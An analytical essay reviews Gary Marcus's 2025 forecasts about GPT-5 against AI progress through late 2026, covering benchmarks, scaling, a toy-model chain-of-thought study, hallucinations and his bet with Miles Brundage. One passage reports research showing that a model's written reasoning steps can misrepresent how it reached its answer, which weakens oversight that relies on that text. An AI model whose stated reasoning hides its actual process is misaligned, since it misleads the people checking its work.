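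Marcus's AGI timeline was closer to Greenblatt's than his rhetoric suggests. In The New York Times he wrote only that the chances of AGI by 2027 "now seem remote". Pressed on X, he said that AGI within four years still seemed "awfully unlikely", but that he might agree to 8 to 15 years. Greenblatt, who was forecasting something slightly different, gave it a 15% chance within a little over three years and about even odds within a little over seven.

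### From GPT-5 to GPT-6

The gloom lasted until about December 2025. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin (2026), who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, credits Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with ending it. This was the first model that many programmers felt they could leave alone with a substantial project. Sceptics inside the industry had been saying that useful agents would need a major new ingredient, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had supplied one. Anthropic had used more data, compute and reinforcement learning, and the model had become reliable enough at each step to get through long tasks.

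Wiblin also points out that Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks had risen two to three times faster since September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, than in the two years before. Other ways of analysing the data show less acceleration. But he says that even on the most pessimistic reading, AI was advancing as fast as ever in late 2025, when newspapers were asking whether progress had stalled.

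By November 2026, GPT-5 had fallen from first place on that index to 71st of 242 models, tied with three others, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. The rank slightly exaggerates the change because companies release many similar models, but the top scores also rose considerably. GPT-5, which had led Grok 4 by three points, scored 150. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 166, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

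| Test | GPT-5 | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics problems) | 22% | 100% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 25% | 55% |
| METR time horizon | 3 hours 23 minutes | 17 hours 25 minutes |

The last figure is rough because METR has too few tasks that long. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Wiblin puts the doubling time since mid-2024 at about four months, considerably shorter than Greenblatt had expected.

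The change was greatest in mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its general language models, working without mathematical software, had disproved a widely believed conjecture about the unit distance problem, the problem of how many pairs among a given number of points can lie exactly one unit apart. In July Wiblin was still slightly surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 at its launch in September, according to Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). A month later OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open question about how closely computers can approximate the solutions to hard optimisation problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described it in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), along with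 a proof that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory.

These results refute the idea that AI in general had stalled. If progress had been leveling off at GPT-5, its successors should have been only slightly better. Instead, within 15 months they were solving problems that the best human specialists had failed to solve.

Progress was much less impressive in messy work, where goals are vague and feedback is slow. The company Andon Labs put an AI system in charge of a real café in Stockholm. The system hired two baristas and dealt with the Swedish authorities, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a café that couldn't cook them, and in two months its bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. On a new test that sets models a month of office work, the best model fully completed a task only about 3% of the time. Wiblin thinks models are getting better at such work, but nobody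 can yet say whether they are catching up with their performance on tidier tasks. On the day GPT-6 Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive and apparently "a genuine advance", but disputed Brockman's claim and predicted that the model would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

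Forecasts shortened again. Wiblin brought his forward by about a year and thought this was typical of the people he read. In March 2026 Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who works for the US government, wrote in a personal capacity that transformative AI within one to four years was "consistent with existing trends". Greenblatt wrote that he would radically shorten his timelines if Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive.

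### How much of this came from scale?

Companies did go back to building bigger models. Hardware had become less of an obstacle by December 2025. According to Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, a single Microsoft data centre in Atlanta could by then have done about 70 training runs the size of GPT-4's in the time GPT-4 took. Together those runs would use about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP, more than the run that OpenAI had lacked the chips for.

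Epoch AI had forecast that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5, though it warned that a shortage of good data might prevent this. The forecast probably came true. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs, according to the Japanese games journalist ずんこ。 (2026), in *AI「GPT-6 Astra」は10万基以上のNVIDIA製GPUでトレーニングされていた*, which is above the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4.5. Latent.Space calls it the first model from Stargate, OpenAI's huge data-centre project, so the chips were presumably also newer and faster. Rumours before the release gave it about 10 trillion parameters, more than five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026). The total compute can't be calculated because the length of the training run is unknown.

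Claude Mythos is better evidence that making models larger still improves them. Anthropic's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily for two years, then rose by about six months' worth in three months with Mythos. Over the next two months, it returned to its earlier rate of growth. Wiblin thinks the most likely explanation is that Anthropic had pre-trained a much larger model, rumoured to have five times as many parameters as its predecessor, which produced a one-off jump. He admits that two data points aren't enough to prove this.

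Anthropic made a lot of progress without enormous training runs. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) and a reply there by Vladimir Nesov, the company recently disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. That limit is about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 but less than a quarter of its estimate for Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, so a larger training run can't explain why those models are better than Grok 3. This fits Marcus's claim that pure scaling is not enough, although Nesov notes that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

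It may not be possible to divide the credit neatly between scale and new methods. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his made-up example, a new network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If a company adopted this design while scaling up, most of the benefit would come from combining the design with the larger scale.

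OpenAI changed several things at once with GPT-6 Astra, including more chips, further reinforcement learning and a "lightly looped" design, which passes data through some of the same layers more than once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" together. To separate their effects, researchers would need something like Meta's Llama 3 series, which has models of several sizes trained in the same way. On the day Astra came out, Marcus complained that, as a scientist, he was disappointed to know so little about how it worked.

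## Do language models still make the kinds of mistakes he described?

Marcus blamed GPT-5's failures on distribution shift, and his main evidence was the Arizona State study. In 1998 he had reported experiments in which neural networks could not reliably extend general rules beyond the space of their training examples. He wrote that the Arizona State team had found "exactly the same thing" in "the latest, greatest models", but the team had not tested any of those models.

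### What the Arizona State study tested

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on an artificial task, so they knew exactly what each model's training data contained. Their standard model had the same general design as GPT-2, but it had only four layers and represented each token with 32 numbers. The blogger Sean Goedecke, who doesn't think the paper is very good, puts the model's size at about 600,000 parameters. GPT-2 had more than a thousand times as many, and GPT-3 more than 150,000 times.

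The models had to transform short strings of letters. One operation shifted every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so AAFQ became NNSD. The other moved the first letter to the end, so AALP became ALPA. In the main experiments, a model had to perform two operations in a row. It wrote down the string after the first operation, which served as its chain of thought, and then the final answer.

A model got the whole chain right every time when tested on the pair of operations it had trained on. A model trained on three of the four possible pairs got 0.01% right when tested on the fourth, which was two shifts in a row. The score was zero when the test used an operation that had never appeared in training.

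Changes in length were just as damaging. A model trained on four-letter strings scored zero on strings of two, three, five or six letters, and tended to add or drop letters until its answer had the usual length. Models trained on two operations failed on one or three. To vary the format, the researchers randomly inserted, deleted or replaced tokens in the question. Insertions reduced performance the most and deletions the least.

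Some of these failures are weaker evidence against the models than they seem. A model can't infer what the marker for "rotate" means if it has never seen it, and neither could a person. Replacing a letter in the string with noise also changes the question.

The missing pair is a fairer test. The model always got the first step right. In one example, it received AAAD and shifted it to NNNQ. It should then have shifted again, which would have restored AAAD, but instead it rotated the string and answered NNQN. In its training data, a rotation had always followed an initial shift, so the model had learned a shortcut that had always worked. Marcus had been describing this kind of failure since 1998.

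It was also easy to repair, since further training on about 0.015% of the unseen material was enough for a model to pick up a new operation quickly. Zhao and colleagues call this a patch because it slightly widens the range of familiar cases without giving the model any capacity for abstract reasoning.

The paper also contains a theorem, according to which the chance of correct reasoning falls exponentially once a task is unfamiliar enough. The proof starts from an assumption that, leaving out a term for the particular task, amounts to

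P = P₀ · a^m · f^n · s

where P₀ is the chance of success on familiar material, m is the number of unfamiliar letters, n is the number of unfamiliar operations, and s applies only if the sequence of operations is new. The factors a, f and s are all below 1. Multiplying by such factors always gives an exponential decline, so the theorem restates the assumption and adds no evidence about real models.

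### From toy models to GPT-5

Zhao and colleagues got similar results with several model sizes and wrote that their principles extend to large pre-trained models, but the version Marcus read included no experiments on such models. The researchers encouraged the confusion by calling their own models "LLMs" throughout, and The Decoder's *Yet another study doubts that LLM reasoning shows true logic* presented the work as a challenge to large language models in general. The paper later appeared in the 2026 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Marcus also cited an Apple study, which was more relevant because Apple's researchers had tested real reasoning models.

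There is good reason to doubt that the result carries over to large language models. A model trained on three combinations of two operations can succeed with a shortcut. A large language model trains on a huge variety of tasks, where a shortcut that works in one place often fails in another, so learning the general rule helps it more. The toy experiment therefore can't show that large models fail to learn the rule, though this argument doesn't prove that they learn it.

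Outsiders also can't easily tell which problems are "outside the training distribution" for a model like GPT-5, because they don't know what was in its training data. If the model fails on a problem, a critic can say the problem was too unfamiliar, and if it succeeds, the critic can say the data must have included something similar. Used this way, distribution shift fits any result, so it can't predict whether a model will solve a given problem.

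ARC-AGI-2 avoids some of this difficulty, because each puzzle has its own rule and the organisers keep some puzzles private. The best score rose from about 16% when GPT-5 came out to 96% by November 2026. Companies can train on similar puzzles, and the Arizona State experiments suggest that even a little practice of this kind can help a lot. But the models still have to work out each new rule from a few examples, which they mostly couldn't do in August 2025.

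Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, considered the construction in OpenAI's October 2026 proof completely new, according to Scott Aaronson. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that chain-of-thought reasoning is a mirage that disappears beyond the training data. The weaker claim that models do worse on unfamiliar problems than on familiar ones is probably still true.

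A model's written steps may not show how it reached its answer. When the Arizona State team trained a model to shift and then rotate, and tested it on rotating and then shifting, it got every answer right and every intermediate step wrong. The order doesn't affect the final string, so the model could apply the steps in the order it had learned and still get the correct result. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that a growing body of research raises similar doubts about large reasoning models. Subbarao Kambhampati, also at Arizona State, calls their intermediate text "mumblings". This matters to anyone who relies on that text to check a model's thinking, but a model can describe its reasoning badly and still solve the problem.

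### Chess, bicycles and invented facts

Marcus's other examples in August 2025 were more concrete. He cited Mathieu Acher, who confirmed soon after the launch that GPT-5 still struggled to follow the rules of chess. A professor at Tufts sent Marcus a conversation in which GPT-5 got completely lost on a simple problem. Marcus also showed that it could not correctly label the parts of a bicycle in an image, which he thought anybody working in a bike shop could do.

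The bicycle picture is weak evidence about how well GPT-5 reasoned because, as some people pointed out at the time, ChatGPT was still using an older model to generate images. Marcus called this hardly a compelling excuse, given that OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 as "fully multimodal". That is a fair complaint about the advertising.

Marcus's most vivid example of a hallucination came from Grok. The psychologist Jonathan Shedler complained that Grok had reversed the conclusion of his well-known paper on psychodynamic therapy. It also gave the effect size of the main study as 0.33, a number that appears nowhere in the paper, instead of 0.97.

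Individual errors like these can disappear quickly. When Marcus tried GPT-5, he found that OpenAI had already fixed a problem with counting the letters in "blueberries". In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Scott Alexander had described a cycle in which someone releases an impressive AI and somebody else, "usually Gary Marcus", finds trivial tasks that it fails. Alexander bet that larger models would fix such failures. Marcus answers that new examples of the same general kind keep turning up.

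Both can be right, because an anecdote shows that an error is possible but not how often it happens. Testing whether models have improved at chess would require counting illegal moves over many games, with the same instructions for each model. It is unclear how often the best models of late 2026 still make illegal moves or mislabel bicycles.

Language models still hallucinate. In *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, Marcus (2026) listed things that people can usually do and machines still can't. The list began with "not make stuff up" and didn't include chess or labelled pictures. In November, Marcus added that the systems "remain poor at following instructions".

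### The seven predictions

Marcus's July 2025 list did very well against GPT-5 and less well against its successors.

| Prediction | GPT-5, August 2025 | Best models, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stupid errors that are hard to foresee | Right | Right, though models manage much longer tasks |
| 2. Unreliable reasoning | Right | Wrong for much of mathematics, right for long and messy tasks |
| 3. Common hallucinations and poor guardrails | Right about hallucinations | Hallucinations persist, but "common" is undefined |
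| 4. No reliable connection to other software | Doubtful | Wrong for programming, unsettled elsewhere |
| 5. Not AGI by itself | Right | Probably right, but disputed |
| 6. Alignment unsolved | Right | Right |
| 7. A shift from scaling to combined systems | Too early to judge | Partly under way |

The first, third and sixth predictions were almost certain to come true. Marcus wrote that GPT-5 would make "a significant number" of stupid errors, but didn't say how many. With hundreds of millions of people using ChatGPT, someone was bound to find plenty of mistakes on the first day. The AI system that ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them would satisfy the same prediction in 2026. Hardly anyone expected GPT-5 to solve alignment, and any chatbot will sometimes give "head-scratchingly bad" advice.

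GPT-5 scored nearly the same as GPT-4 on the recycled list, even though it could complete far longer software tasks. The list is therefore a poor measure of progress.

More specific forecasts can go wrong quickly, even when the forecaster expects rapid progress. In mid-January, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) predicted how long a software task AI would be able to complete by the end of the year. By early March, the figure already looked clearly too low. Its prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026 was in serious doubt by the summer.

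Marcus's second prediction was riskier because it included mathematical reasoning. He was right about GPT-5, which could do impressive mathematics but not dependably. He would be wrong to say the same, without qualification, of models that prove famous conjectures. He still has a strong case on long, complex tasks with vague goals, such as the simulated month of office work.

The fourth prediction, about connecting GPT-5 to other software, was the riskiest. GPT-5 could already solve most of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, which requires changing code so that it passes automatic tests. By late 2026 companies were routinely using agents that write code, run it, read the error messages and try again. Programmers have largely got past the obstacle to building useful agents that Marcus described, though he can still say that these agents aren't reliable enough, especially outside programming.

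On the fifth, most people would agree that GPT-5 was not AGI, though GPT-6 Astra's status is disputed. Marcus also hedged with the words "by itself" and "without external aids". Today's best systems normally work with tools, so he could discount much of what they do.

The deadline for the seventh prediction is still years away. As Marcus expected, companies no longer rely on making models bigger, and they combine language models with other programs. There is much less sign of the "more built-in knowledge" he also expected. The main dispute is now whether the use of these other programs counts as a victory for him.

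### Do tools count as symbolic AI?

In May 2026, METR's time horizon for Claude Mythos caused alarm on social media. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus called the model "awfully good at coding" compared with its predecessors, but he thought much of the recent improvement probably came from symbolic tools rather than scaling. He named code interpreters, which run programs; verification, which checks results; and harnesses, the software that gives a model tools and feeds back the results. He called this "yet another vindication of neurosymbolic AI".

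He has a point about why progress has been uneven. An interpreter runs a program exactly, whatever numbers go in, which is the advantage Marcus claimed for symbols in 2022. A formal proof checker such as Lean can reject a faulty proof, however convincing it sounds. Both also supply the clear right-or-wrong signal that reinforcement learning needs. These tools plausibly explain why models have improved faster at mathematics and programming than at running a café.

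But a language model writes the programs, decides when to run them and works out what to do when they fail. Interpreters and proof checkers existed long before 2025, and they became much more useful because the models using them had improved. The model that disproved the unit distance conjecture in May 2026 worked without mathematical software, so running such tools can't explain that result, though checkers may well have helped in training.

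Marcus's claim of vindication is also hard to reconcile with his fourth prediction. In July 2025 he doubted that anyone could reliably connect a language model to other programs, but ten months later he gave such connections much of the credit for AI's progress.

Whether Marcus was right about neurosymbolic AI depends on what "neurosymbolic" means. He has long used the word broadly enough to include AlphaGo, and by that definition a chatbot with a code interpreter qualifies. But in 2025 he was asking for more, including "genuinely new architectures" with explicit knowledge and world models "at their very core". Adding a code interpreter to a language model doesn't meet those demands. The broad version of his view has held up well, but the companies that supposedly needed to hear it were already building such systems in 2025.

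A small project shows that symbolic methods can still contribute something of their own. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that solves ARC-AGI puzzles by searching for short programs that reproduce the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for $0.000035 each. Case and Danger then combined it with the previous year's best neural entry in a contest with limited computing power. The combined system scored 31.53%, which they present as better than either could do alone. This tests Marcus's idea more directly than a chatbot with a Python interpreter does, and the result supports him. The best score on ARC-AGI-2 is about three times as high, but it was achieved on much less restricted hardware.

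Marcus's other objection in May was that METR's headline measure requires a model to succeed only half the time. One reader commented on the post that this is fine for a researcher who checks every result but useless for a company that sends the output straight to customers. Marcus also wrote that the graph doesn't address reliability "at all". But METR publishes a version for 80% success, which Marcus noted has the same general shape at a much lower level. So the tasks that models complete fairly reliably are getting longer too. Neither version measures the length of tasks that models can complete 99% of the time, the reliability many jobs require.

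By October he was less sure what to make of the evidence. After OpenAI released its large batch of mathematical results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that the system might be "a legitimate step toward AGI", or it might be a clever use of Lean and artificial training data that would not work outside mathematics. He thought nobody outside OpenAI could tell which, because the company hadn't disclosed the model's design, its failure rate or how it had interacted with Lean.

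### The bet with Miles Brundage

Marcus has one prediction with a deadline and judges. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (30 December 2024), he and Brundage bet on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus chooses.

Four of the tasks are things that ordinary adults can do or learn:

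- follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters without inventing anything
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without obvious hallucinations
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours

Two tasks require professional skill: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and reliably producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language. The last four are at the limit of human ability. With little or no human help, AI would have to write Pulitzer-quality books and Oscar-quality screenplays, and make Nobel-quality discoveries. It would also have to translate arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

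The two men excluded physical tasks and ruled out using ten completely separate systems. The judges can allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task, so AI doesn't lose a point just because no company has tried it. Both men agreed that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence.

On 2 September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". He gave no test results. A month later OpenAI released a version of its Unique Games proof that Lean could check. This is relevant to the last task but not enough to complete it, because under the amended rules AI must convert 20 proofs from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. Brundage could also argue that the release completes the discovery task, if the judges accept mathematics and consider the work paradigm-shifting.

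Marcus is still well placed to win. Soon after the bet, the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance, even though forecasters there thought AI was 99% likely to be able to answer questions about a novel reliably before 2030. Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two of the tasks. If it can't write either Pulitzer-quality books or Oscar-quality screenplays by the end of 2027, he could lose because of a single invented case in a legal brief.
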